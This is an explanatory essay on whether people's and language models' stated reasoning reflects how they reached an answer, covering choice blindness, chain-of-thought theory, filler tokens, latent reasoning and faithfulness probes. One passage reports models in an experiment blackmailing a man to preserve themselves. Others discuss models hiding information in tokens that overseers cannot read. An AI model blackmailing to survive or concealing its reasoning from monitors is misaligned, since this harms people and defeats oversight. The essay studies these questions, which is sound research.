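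Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies could not show that people are never right. Their standard still applies to Dina's report that she tried 2, 3, 5 and 7. An outsider could guess this because schools teach that method, so her report is weak evidence that she remembers doing it. If she adds that she first thought 7 times 12 was 91 and had to correct herself, that is stronger evidence, because an outsider would be unlikely to guess it.

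In 1976, Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason tested how well people could justify solutions they had been given. They used Wason's selection task, in which four cards show, for example, A, D, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it.

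Evans and Wason told different groups that different solutions were correct and asked them to explain why. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and they were generally confident in those reasons even when the solution was wrong. They had not reached the solutions themselves, so they were not misreporting their own reasoning. But if people can confidently justify an answer they were given, a confident justification from Remy or Gus is poor evidence of how he reached his.

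### Choices that people never made

The stockings experiment showed that position must have influenced some shoppers, but not which ones. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

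The researchers excluded two people who had seen through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 switched trials. People noticed 13 per cent of the switches at once, and no more than 26 per cent even counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. When they described such an experiment to the people who had missed every switch, 84 per cent said they would have noticed.

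Independent raters then found that explanations from switched and ordinary trials were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident. Some explanations were clearly invented, because they cited features that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. Other people praised the woman's smile when she looked solemn in the photograph they now held, so they apparently still remembered something about their original choice.

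Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. People chose between two samples. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked people to try the supposedly chosen sample again and explain their choice. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

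These results show only that a listener cannot tell invented explanations from ordinary ones. They don't necessarily mean that people usually invent their reasons, though Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which invention is the norm and truthful reporting is what needs proof. Someone who is holding a photograph when an experimenter asks why they chose it may also just describe what they like about the face in front of them. That can be a sincere judgment of the face even if it is a false account of how they chose. Similarly, "91 is 7 times 13, so it is not prime" can be a good proof even if the person giving it reached the answer another way.

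Choosing a face is also not much like inferring a conclusion from premises, and some people may have had no reasons for their choice to remember. But a related experiment tested moral opinions, for which people usually expect to have reasons. The researchers secretly reversed people's answers on a questionnaire. More than half of the participants often missed the reversal and gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had first said.

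The strong version of the view that reasoning is an account given afterwards had trouble with the case of Gus after he forgot his hunch. Choice blindness also provides real cases of this kind. The person holding the wrong photograph sincerely defends a choice she never made, and the experimenters know this only because they saw her point to the other photograph.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, but for some of the choices an interviewer helped people describe how they had made them. With this help, people detected 80 per cent of the switches. This suggests that people can often recover more about a choice than they do when someone simply asks for their reasons. However, the interview may also have made them look more carefully or become suspicious. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the switches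 if the task had been to look for them. People could also detect a switch by remembering which woman they chose, without knowing why they chose her.

### Rejecting one's own argument

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, applied the same trick to arguments. They expected people to be stricter with other people's arguments than with their own, as Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts. In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online and wrote an argument for each answer. In such a problem, a shop sells apples among other fruit, and none of the apples are organic. It follows that some of the shop's fruit is not organic, but people are tempted to conclude that none of it is.

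The participants then saw each problem again, along with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different answer, supposedly from another participant. On one problem, Trouche and colleagues swapped the labels, so that a participant saw an answer she had not given labelled as hers, and her real answer and argument labelled as someone else's. She could keep the answer she thought was hers or accept the argument.

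When the researchers revealed the trick, 53 per cent said they had noticed it. Of those who had not noticed, 56 per cent had rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for invalid answers and 41 per cent of their arguments for valid ones. The results were similar in a second experiment with 174 people, in which those who missed the trick rejected 58 per cent of their own arguments.

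If an argument had persuaded someone of her answer, it would probably persuade her again a few minutes later. Often it didn't, so the argument may not have done much to produce her answer. But the false label could also explain the result. If a participant thinks she chose the other answer, changing her mind takes a better argument than supporting what she already believes. That might be why people rejected so many arguments for valid answers.

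Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the experiments, points out that the analysis left out everyone who said they had noticed the trick, and that these people tended to be the better reasoners. Some of those who missed it may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. So the rejection rates are good evidence that people can write arguments they don't find convincing, but they don't show how often careful reasoners do this.

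### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of a report depends on when people give it and what the researcher asks for. While someone works on a problem, their short-term memory holds the small amount of information they are attending to. If they talk as they work, they can put this information into words before they forget it. Ericsson and Simon call this concurrent verbalization, but it is better known as thinking aloud. People give a retrospective report after the task, when they may have forgotten some of the information.

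This is how they explain Nisbett and Wilson's results. If a person never attended to something, it was never in short-term memory in a form they could report. When an experimenter asks about it anyway, the person has to infer an answer, and will naturally infer what an outsider would. The shoppers were probably attending to the stockings rather than to their positions on the table, so they had no memory of a position effect to report.

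Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization:

- At Level 1, people say aloud what is already in words in their minds. Dina might mutter, "Three, no. Five, no."
- At Level 2, they have to translate something into words, such as a mental picture of 91 dots arranged in rows.
- At Level 3, they have to select or work out something they would not otherwise have attended to. Dina would be doing this if she had to explain why she was testing only prime divisors.

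They predicted that Levels 1 and 2 would not change how people think, but that Level 3 could. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who talked while they worked with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Every kind of verbal report tended to slow people down.

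The improvement means that asking people to explain their reasoning can change it. Suppose Dina is asked to explain her method as she goes, and this makes her realise that she can stop at 7, because a number below 100 that is not prime must have a prime factor below 10. Her explanation would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to how people reason when nobody asks them to explain, because having to give it improved her reasoning.

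Talking can have an average effect near zero and still harm performance on particular tasks. Some studies have found that it interferes with recognising faces and with problems that people solve through sudden insight. Much of the process in those tasks may never reach short-term memory in words. Unchanged performance also doesn't show that a report is complete. Dina might perform just as well while reciting the alphabet, but a listener would learn nothing about her reasoning.

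Ericsson and Simon treated reports as data to be explained, like reaction times or eye movements, without assuming that they were accurate. They looked for details that a person could hardly produce without remembering what happened. People who say only that they used subgoals to solve a problem might have inferred this from the kind of problem it was. But if they immediately name a specific subgoal that is relevant and fits other evidence, the report is harder to explain unless they remember it. Dina's mistake about 7 times 12 is the same kind of evidence, and it also meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard of doing better than an outsider.

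The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often report the intermediate results of their thinking. In their example, an acquaintance said he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They objected that he had reported an intermediate result, not the process of remembering, since he still could not say how he had retrieved his uncle's name.

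That is right, but intermediate results are often what we want to know about. Dina may be able to report whether she had the factors before she reached her verdict, even if she doesn't know how "13" came to mind when she divided 91 by 7. Remy has less to report, because the answer came to him from memory. Ericsson and Simon also note that a process can become automatic with practice and leave few intermediate steps to report.

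Thinking aloud does not show that the thoughts people report produced their answer. If Gus had kept his hunch to himself while he searched for factors, he would have said "7 times 13" on a recording before announcing that 91 was not prime, just as Dina would have.

### Asking for the answer twice

Researchers can test whether an answer came before reflection by asking for it twice. In the two-response method, people give the quickest answer they can, then think about the problem and answer again. In a 2017 paper, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made the method stricter by imposing a short deadline on the first answer and giving people something else to remember at the same time, so that they had little opportunity to reflect. People could take extra time for the second answer.

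In later experiments, Bago and De Neys asked people how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. They found that many of the people who got this well-known problem right had already given the right answer under time pressure. Many psychologists had assumed that these people first thought of 10 cents and then corrected themselves.

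The second experiment by Trouche and colleagues used a similar method. Participants first gave a "fast, intuitive answer" to each problem, though without a strict deadline. They then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Among the 86 people who later missed the swapped labels, 46 gave the valid answer to the problem in question at first, but only 37 did after writing their argument. The published percentages imply that 35 of those 37 had been right the first time, so only two people moved from an invalid answer to the valid one, while eleven abandoned a valid answer.

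Trouche and colleagues concluded that reasoning mostly provided post hoc justifications for intuitive answers. That seems right for many of these participants, though this group may have been paying less attention. But an early correct answer does not by itself show that the later reasoning did nothing.

Suppose Dina blurts out that 91 is not prime and then starts dividing. If she had found that none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divided it, she would have changed her answer, so her final answer depends on her search even though it matches her first. Someone who would have kept the first answer regardless of the result would give the same two responses. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary what people find when they reflect and see whether their answers change. Trouche and colleagues did something like this when they gave people another participant's supposed argument, and answers improved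 even on the problems where the researchers had not swapped the labels.

A quick answer can also come from reasoning done long before the experiment, as Remy's does if he did the division at school. Later reflection can give an answer a new basis, as it may have for Gus.

The two-response method measures how long people take to answer, not how long inferring takes. If Dina answers in three seconds, she spends some of that time reading the question and some choosing a response. A defender of the process view can say that she spent another part inferring, and Kietzmann can reply, as he could about any reaction time, that she spent it on something else. A shorter deadline would not settle the disagreement, because both can explain why she needs some time and makes more mistakes when she has less.

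## Whether printed steps do part of a model's computing

If 91 turns out to be difficult, Dina can think for longer. A language model can't do this within a forward pass, because every pass goes through the same number of layers. The model can do many calculations in parallel in each layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. After the last layer, the model can continue only by printing a token and starting another pass.

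A model may not need printed steps to factor a number as small as 91. The factors may be stored in its weights from training, as they are in Remy's memory from school, or the model may be able to find them in one pass. Printed steps matter more when a task has many stages that each depend on the one before.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A model gets a list of six swaps and has to give the final order.

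| Swap | Positions to exchange | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A B C D E |
| 1 | first and second | B A C D E |
| 2 | second and fifth | B E C D A |
| 3 | third and fourth | B E D C A |
| 4 | first and third | D E B C A |
| 5 | fourth and fifth | D E B A C |
| 6 | second and fourth | D A B E C |

If the model prints the row after each swap, every line is easy to work out. To print the last one, it needs only the fifth line, D E B A C, and the sixth swap. It can ignore the first five swaps because the fifth line already shows their result. With six thousand swaps, each line would take about as much work as it does with six.

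If the model has to answer immediately, it must handle all six swaps in a single pass. Their order matters, so counting them isn't enough. Doing the sixth swap before the fifth, for example, gives D C B A E. But the model could combine swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and 5 and 6 into a third, all at the same time, and then combine the results. Six swaps take three rounds of this and 64 swaps take six, since doubling the list adds only one round. A few layers can therefore handle many swaps, but any fixed number of layers will be too few if the list is long enough.

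In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to work out the combined result of a list of rearrangements of five objects. Even when training supplied the correct running result at every position, a two-layer model that printed no steps could follow only about 8 rearrangements. A four-layer model could follow about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Models that printed the running result after every rearrangement were right every time on lists of up to 128.

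Models that printed only some of the running results did no better than chance. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain must grow with its input, but a lack of layers can't be the whole explanation. A model that prints every second result has to combine only two rearrangements per pass, and four layers can handle far more than that. The models probably failed to learn the skipped steps rather than being unable to compute them.

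### What the theorems prove

Theorists study these limits by comparing a transformer to a circuit of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input (like n² or n³ for an input of length n) and the gates can compute the majority value of their inputs. Another class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow by one level or so each time the input doubles in length, as combining swaps in pairs requires.

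Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, tracking five cups is one of those problems, and no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for lists of every length. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this holds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much printed steps add.

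| Printed steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | nothing outside TC⁰ |
| about log n | nothing outside L, the problems a computer can solve with very little working memory |
| about n | everything that a machine with a fixed set of states can decide by reading the input once |
| any polynomial in n | exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

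The cups fall under the third row, because five cups have only 120 possible orders and a machine with 120 states can keep track of them. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which the second row helps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why so few steps add little. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a wide circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one the model would have printed.

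The results in the table depend on the assumption that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that steps make new problems solvable also uses an idealised transformer. Each of its attention heads, the parts that look up earlier positions, gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. No position can attend to itself, and each layer may rescale a chosen part of its input instead of the whole.

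Li and colleagues assume a fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Under this assumption, a fixed-depth transformer without printed steps can't even determine whether a long list contains an odd or an even number of swaps. With T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, though Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length. In their proof, the transformer prints the output of one gate per step. Each output goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can use all its layers to build on it.

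Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for school mathematics done modulo a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, or solve systems of linear equations of every size, in one pass. But if the transformer writes out its working, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. The working in their proof is ordinary mathematical notation, with one operation per line.

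The negative results apply to every transformer of a given depth, regardless of training, but only when the input is long enough. They don't show that any particular model needs printed steps for six swaps. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them. For some other tasks, a model may run out of layers on shorter inputs than it does with the cups. According to *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that tasks combining more steps than a transformer has layers are exponentially harder for it without a chain of thought.

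### Dots in place of steps

The theorems show that passing results forward can help. It doesn't follow that every useful token contains a result. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer on a problem called 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of items and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring tens. Suppose the items are

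- A = 05
- B = 75
- C = 22
- D = 13

The answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in both columns.

One way to solve this is to add up every pair and then look for a third item that cancels the total. A and B make 70, A and C make 27, and so on. None of these sums depends on another, so the model can compute them in parallel at different positions in the text. Without dots, the model failed. When Pfau and colleagues put a row of dots between the problem and the answer, it got every problem right. On a second task it got 94 per cent right.

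The dots gave the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. At any position, a layer can use only what the layer below it has produced, there and at earlier positions. If a value first appears in layer 40 above one dot, the model can't use it above the next dot until layer 41. But a printed result enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Dots can therefore help with 3SUM, where the work divides into independent parts, but no number of them would let a model follow an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

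The model did not easily learn to use dots. Pfau and colleagues had to train it on written chains that listed the pair sums in the same side-by-side pattern. Chains in which later steps used earlier results did not teach it to use dots. At the time, such meaningless symbols, called filler tokens, did not help commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

Some recent models do benefit from filler tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites work by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that link three facts. Brauer, Verdun and Marks found similar gains in two large models with published weights, neither specially trained with filler. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 went from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2 from 18 to 36. Other gains were much smaller. DeepSeek V3 improved only from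 21 to 24 per cent when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

Brauer and colleagues also looked at what the models computed above the dots, using the logit lens, a method that translates the activity at a given layer and position into the tokens it most resembles. In problems like the tungsten question, where the two facts are 74 and 6, the first fact tended to appear above the early dots and the second above later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

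To check that the answer depended on this activity, they used questions that asked the model to add a given number to a numerical fact. They replaced the stored values above the dots with values from a question about a different fact. The answer to that other question rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidates, and the model printed it 13 per cent of the time. So the values above the dots held information that the model used, though a reader would see only punctuation.

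### Training on the steps for another maze

Dots have no meaning that could be wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested steps that looked meaningful but belonged to a different problem. The researchers trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path came after a record of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps exploring whichever cell looks most promising, based on the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step the models printed, which is not possible with pages of English.

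Some models trained on correct records of searches for a path through a maze. Others trained on records swapped between mazes, so the search steps before each path were unrelated to the maze being solved. The two groups performed about equally well, but the models trained on swapped records did better on types of maze absent from the training data. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes printed an invalid search followed by a correct path. Further training by reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without making the searches more valid.

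This is good evidence against assuming that a correct answer came from valid steps. It is weaker evidence that the steps do no computing, because the answer, a path through a maze, is itself a long list of moves. The model prints the moves one by one, and each becomes input for the next pass. Even if the search record contributes nothing, the model can still work through the maze in stages while it prints its answer. It can't do this in the cups task, where the answer is only five letters long.

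Irrelevant records must still have some effect, because models trained on solutions alone did worse than models trained with correct records. In *Position*, a 2025 paper with many of the same authors, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the tokens act as a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance but object to calling them thoughts.

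Their example is DeepSeek's R1, which sometimes prints "aha" in the middle of a problem. When a person says "aha", it may mark a sudden change of mind. They argue that a model has no such internal state to change, and that its next pass differs from the last only by the extra token. They are right that the word alone proves nothing. But the next pass can also recompute whatever led to "aha", as Levy and colleagues' account of the stored values implies. If the model has just found that 7 divides 91, later passes can use that result whether or not it prints "aha".

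### Tokens as stored state

Levy and colleagues, who compared a model to a forgetful person at a whiteboard, treat the printed sequence as the stored state of a computation, like the numbers a program saves between rounds. A saved state contains the information needed for the next round, which may be very different from a description of what happened in the last one.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each one after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so a simple program can compute the next number from those already on the list. The program uses 14 to compute 42, but the list doesn't explain how the program did it. The list also doesn't determine the method. Another program could compute two numbers per round and print only the second, so a reader would see 1, 5, 42.

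A third program could add 10 to each intermediate number before printing it and subtract 10 after reading it back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and its answer would be 42. Someone who took the list at face value would get every number wrong, although the program worked correctly. Similarly, a model could in principle use the sentence "I need to reconsider this approach" to store information unrelated to reconsidering.

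That possibility doesn't show that models do this. Levy and colleagues suggest they might not, because models learn from enormous amounts of text in which words have their usual meanings, and a private code might conflict with that training or take extra computation. In the cups task, "D E B A C" is already a compact record of everything the next pass needs, so putting it in a private code would not help the model. Levy and colleagues leave open whether natural language has a real advantage over other media.

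The maze experiments aren't clear evidence of a private code either. The models trained on swapped records learned to imitate searches of other mazes, and that training didn't obviously reward them for encoding information about the current maze in the text.

### Passing on results without words

A model doesn't have to turn its intermediate results into words. He and colleagues discuss several designs that avoid doing so, an approach researchers call latent reasoning. In one, by Shibo Hao and colleagues, the model feeds a hidden vector (a list of numbers from its internal activity) back into itself in place of a printed token. Other designs run the same block of layers repeatedly before the model prints anything.

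In the cups example, a vector could hold the order D E B A C without the model ever printing those letters. So the theorems show only that long serial tasks need some way of passing results from one round to the next, whether or not it is readable. He and colleagues argue that the number of rounds must still grow with the problem when the rounds are hidden. A model trained to do all the work of its chain inside one pass, or in a fixed number of hidden rounds, faces the same limit as a model that answers immediately.

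Ordinary models can also generate their own filler. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 examples and told it not to reason in words. It produced filler in 71 per cent of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 29 per cent to 39 per cent with dots and 46 per cent with counting. However, filler adds positions, not depth, so it does not replace feeding results back.

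Hidden results can sometimes be read. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the model's internal activity at the filler tokens in 82 to 94 per cent of cases, using another language model to pick the likely values from a list of decoded tokens. But they chose tasks with a few clear intermediate values, and a long proof would be much harder to decode.

### When the readable content does the work

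The experiments with dots and mazes show that tokens can help even when they have no readable meaning. On harder serial tasks, there is good evidence that models need the content of the chain. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, a version of their rearrangement problem in words, asking for the final orientation of an object after a series of rotations. With its full chain, the model was right 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. With filler or no chain, it was right at most 3 per cent of the time, compared with just under 2 per cent for guessing.

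The theorems don't explain why Qwen3-32B failed at four rearrangements without written steps, since a two-layer model trained specifically on such problems could follow about eight. In practice, a general-purpose model may need written steps on problems much shorter than those for which its depth makes them unavoidable.

He and colleagues also found large effects on ordinary mathematics. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On one year's problems from AIME, a harder contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Larger models solved more of MATH-500 without a chain, but they needed one for about the same share of problems as smaller models did.

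These tests can't distinguish readable meaning from a private code, because filler would destroy both, along with any statement of the answer already in the chain. Brauer and colleagues' comparison of dots with written working is more helpful. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations over dots, its internal activity looked like one ordinary pass spread over more positions. When it wrote out its working, each intermediate value appeared in its internal activity just before the model printed it. At least on these problems, the model seems to have written the numbers it had just computed.

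In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described how much researchers still disagree. Kambhampati compared the printed tokens to words people mumble to jog their memory, when the words themselves hardly matter. He thinks models mostly do "approximate retrieval" from their training data. He also doubted that a model would really describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because he considers that much harder than guessing the solution.

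Theorems about long serial problems suggest the opposite. Feng and colleagues considered the same intuition, that having to write out all the working makes a model's job harder, and proved that a small transformer could write the working for problems it could not answer directly. In the cups example, printing the next row is much easier than guessing the last one. But Kambhampati was talking about what language models learn from their training, and a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that models learn them. His account is more plausible for familiar problems, where a few related words might be enough to bring up a known solution.

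William Merrill, who co-wrote both the theorems about steps and the paper on dots, told Quanta that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." This fits his theorems, which require a chain to carry information from one pass to the next, but not in a form people can read.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismissed some of Apple researchers' earlier critical results as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Other researchers told Quanta that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. That is a fair objection to the maze experiments, but it applies equally to the evidence from Qwen3-32B that the content of the printed steps matters.

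According to Quanta, OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought behind its 2026 proof about the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Two human experts rewrote that summary with the help of another model, though Bubeck presented the chain of thought as something anyone could inspect. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outside researchers can't yet repeat these experiments on those models.

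## Whether a model's answer is settled before its steps

Gus looked for factors only after he had reached his verdict, and a language model might do something similar. By the time it has processed the question about 91, its internal activity may already favour "not prime". It could then write the factors first and end with the answer it would have given anyway.

Researchers test whether a model's answer is settled before its steps in three ways. They change the written steps and see whether the answer changes, train a probe to predict the answer from the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the answer and steps change accordingly. The last two methods require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can use them only on open models.

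### Changing the steps

The simplest test is to cut a chain of thought short and make the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer after two sentences as after twenty, it didn't need the other eighteen to reach that answer. A researcher can also insert a mistake into the chain and see whether it carries through to the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did both with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which they expected written reasoning to help. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that Lanham and colleagues found that the amount of post hoc reasoning varied widely and that larger models tended to be less faithful.

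These tests can understate how much the steps matter. If Dina read "7 times 13 is 81" in her own notes, she would probably notice the mistake and still say that 91 is not prime. A model that keeps its answer after a researcher corrupts its chain may have ignored the chain, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake.

Cutting a chain short can also hide the step that mattered most. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first headed for 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal, which gave 419,430, a number that needs 19 binary digits. The model then wrote that the two answers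 disagreed, checked its arithmetic and found that it had counted a leading zero. If a researcher forces an answer right after the thirteenth sentence, that sentence seems to have had no effect, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model finish. They restarted the chain 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. In the first set, they counted only the runs in which the model wrote something different in that sentence's place. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answers most. When the model was forced to answer early, calculations had seemed to matter most, but a plan may make a calculation almost inevitable.

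The study covered 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, so the question alone can't have fixed the answer. Everything after the point where more than 98 per cent of the runs agreed was also left out. The results therefore show that a model's answer can take shape during the chain, but not how often this happens.

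Removing a sentence once may not be enough, because the model often repeats the idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. In one scenario, four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed a man over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had more effect. The statements about survival therefore look more like post hoc reasoning than causes of the decision.

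Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences are a poor substitute for ones the model might have produced itself. When they inserted handwritten doubts or ethical objections into the blackmail chains, the surrounding text showed no effect 24 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for sentences sampled from the model at that point. Handwritten edits also barely changed the model's decisions, while sampled sentences sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Earlier experiments with handwritten mistakes may therefore have understated how much the steps matter.

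If all 100 runs end in "not prime", resampling cannot show whether the model settled on that answer before the chain began or worked it out afresh each time, as Dina would if she repeated her divisions.

### Reading the answer before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside the models before they had printed anything. They tested two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. Their four tasks all had yes-or-no answers:

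- **Anachronisms:** whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima.
- **Social judgment:** whether an action is appropriate.
- **Sports:** whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.
- **Logical deduction:** whether a conclusion follows from a few facts about, say, the order of three books on a shelf.

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the colon. For 500 training questions, they averaged this activity separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and for those it went on to answer "no". The difference between the averages gave them a direction:

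$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the activity for a new question points along $w$. They scored its predictions on 500 other questions by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the chain with either three dots or a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The gains in the table are averages over the five models, and the other columns give the lowest and highest results.

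| Task | Gain in accuracy from the chain | Probe score before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgment | none | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 10 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe was almost perfect on the two tasks where the chain made little difference to accuracy. It was weakest on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues think the models compute much of the answer during the chain. Sports fits this pattern less well, because the chain helped almost as much as it did on logical deduction, but the probe still did fairly well.

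### What a good probe score leaves open

Predicting a model's answer early with a probe doesn't by itself show that the answer was already settled. The probe may have picked up a guess or information that the model doesn't use, or later steps may still change the answer.

The answers models give without a chain of reasoning help show whether they were guessing. On social judgment, the models almost never changed their answer when the chain was removed, so they weren't guessing. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question changes its answer half the time, so one that changed 20 per cent of its answers could have been guessing on two questions in five.

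A probe can accurately predict a model's final answer from its internal activity even when the model often doesn't reach that answer without its reasoning steps. On sports questions, a probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's final answers with a score of 0.96. But without the chain of thought, the model changed its answer 52 per cent of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

On logical deduction, two of the Qwen models always gave the same answer without the chain as with it, although the probe scored only about 0.7. Either the answer was present in a form that a simple probe can't detect, or the models computed it in the few forward passes after the dots. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model needed its chain.

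Even a good probe may detect something other than an answer. When Cox and colleagues translated their directions into tokens, they tended to find general concepts, such as "impossible" on the anachronism task. Similarly, someone who hears about an iPhone at Iwo Jima may notice that something is wrong before considering the question. Cox and colleagues think it is reasonable to call such a concept the model's answer if it determines what the model will say. That seems fair for a question with one step, but on a longer problem, noticing that something is wrong may be only the first step.

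The wrong chains show that an early answer can still change. The models hardly needed a chain for the anachronism questions, yet every model changed more than half its answers when the chain supported the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly". The model had it before the steps, but the steps could change it, just as further thought can change a person's quick first answer.

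### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the direction could affect the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activity at every token after the prompt. They used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they added vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to $w$.

Pushing along $w$ changed more answers than random pushes did for every model and task. As the random pushes got stronger, the rate at which they changed answers approached 50 per cent, as one would expect from a model that can no longer do the task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which resisted random pushes better.

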